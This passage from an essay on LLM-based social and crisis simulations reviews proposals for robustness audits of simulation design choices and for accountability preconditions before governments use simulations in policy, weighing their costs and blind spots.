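Ye and colleagues want audits of this kind to be required before researchers draw scientific conclusions from simulations. They list 13 kinds of choices that an audit can vary. Eight are part of the simulation itself, such as the model, the agents' memory or who may talk to whom. Five affect only how the same information is presented to the model, such as its format, order or wording. An audit should cover more when the claim is stronger, with the least coverage for an exploratory idea, more for a claim about why something happens, and the most for policy advice.

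An "audit card" sets out the procedure. The researcher states the claim, decides which choices to vary, records in advance which results would uphold the claim, reports the results, and limits the claim to the conditions in which it held. Suppose the claim is that a collapse of the talks makes war more likely. If the effect disappears when the generals' descriptions are rewritten as bullet points, the claim depends on the implementation and isn't evidence about crises. If it disappears only when the neighbour has no ally, the claim may still be sound for countries with allies, and the researcher has learned something about its limits.

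This would expose much of the accidental steering described so far, including the effect of wording on social balance. Recording the criteria in advance matters too, because a designer could otherwise vary a dozen things and report only the ones that made no difference.

An audit can't detect a fault that all the versions share. If Red's instructions in every version of the border crisis are to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the chance of war may stay at 40% through ten formats and four models, and the result will look robust. An audit would also miss an error common to all the models, such as overestimating how readily leaders use nuclear weapons. None of the 13 categories specifically covers whether agents can work out what a study is for. Ye and colleagues present robustness as an addition to realism, not a replacement for it, and concede that even a claim that survives the audit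 may be weaker than evidence from human subjects.

The usual objection is cost. With three versions of each of the 13 choices, four models and 30 runs per version, varying one choice at a time takes 3,240 runs. That is affordable for a short game but expensive for a long crisis. Varying one choice at a time also misses effects that appear only when choices are combined, as with the goal and the deadline above. Testing every combination would mean about 1.6 million versions for each model. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything, and advise concentrating on the choices most closely connected to the claim. This is reasonable, but the designer still has to guess which choices matter, and few people would have guessed that bullet points do.

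### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, doubt that technical checks can be enough. When a government uses simulations to choose a policy, nobody ever observes what would have happened under the policies it rejected, so accuracy on past data can't settle whether the simulation was right about a policy's effect. This problem applies less to forecasts, which we can check against later events.

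They propose three preconditions. Governments shouldn't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, simulate populations without their participation, or simulate without accountability. Accountability includes a public record of who commissioned the simulation and who chose the scenarios, validation by someone the commissioning body doesn't control, and a formal way for affected people to contest the results. Developers would also publish and update reports on how they built and tested a simulation and how others have used it.

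These rules are meant to catch a vested interest in the answer, which an audit by the designers could easily miss. A ministry that wants a new border fence could commission twenty scenarios that all end in an incursion, and each might pass every test of format and wording. A record of who chose the endings would expose the problem, and an independent validator would presumably ask for some peaceful runs. Participation can also expose wrong assumptions. People who live near the border know which road they would take in an evacuation, and the model may have routed them along a different one.

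The rules would do less about unintended steering. A designer who doesn't know that a table makes agents more hostile won't record the table as a decision, and an independent validator may not think to change it. Luo and colleagues also go too far in treating any divergence between a simulation and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. People often mispredict what they will do in an emergency, so a divergence doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

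Participation is hardest to arrange for simulations where steering could do the most damage. Residents can help a city design a simulation of a housing policy, but a defence ministry simulating a crisis can't ask the neighbouring country's generals to check how it has simulated them, and it will probably keep the prompts secret from its own public too. It could still give an independent team with security clearance the prompts, the discarded runs and enough computing time to rerun the simulation without the goal.
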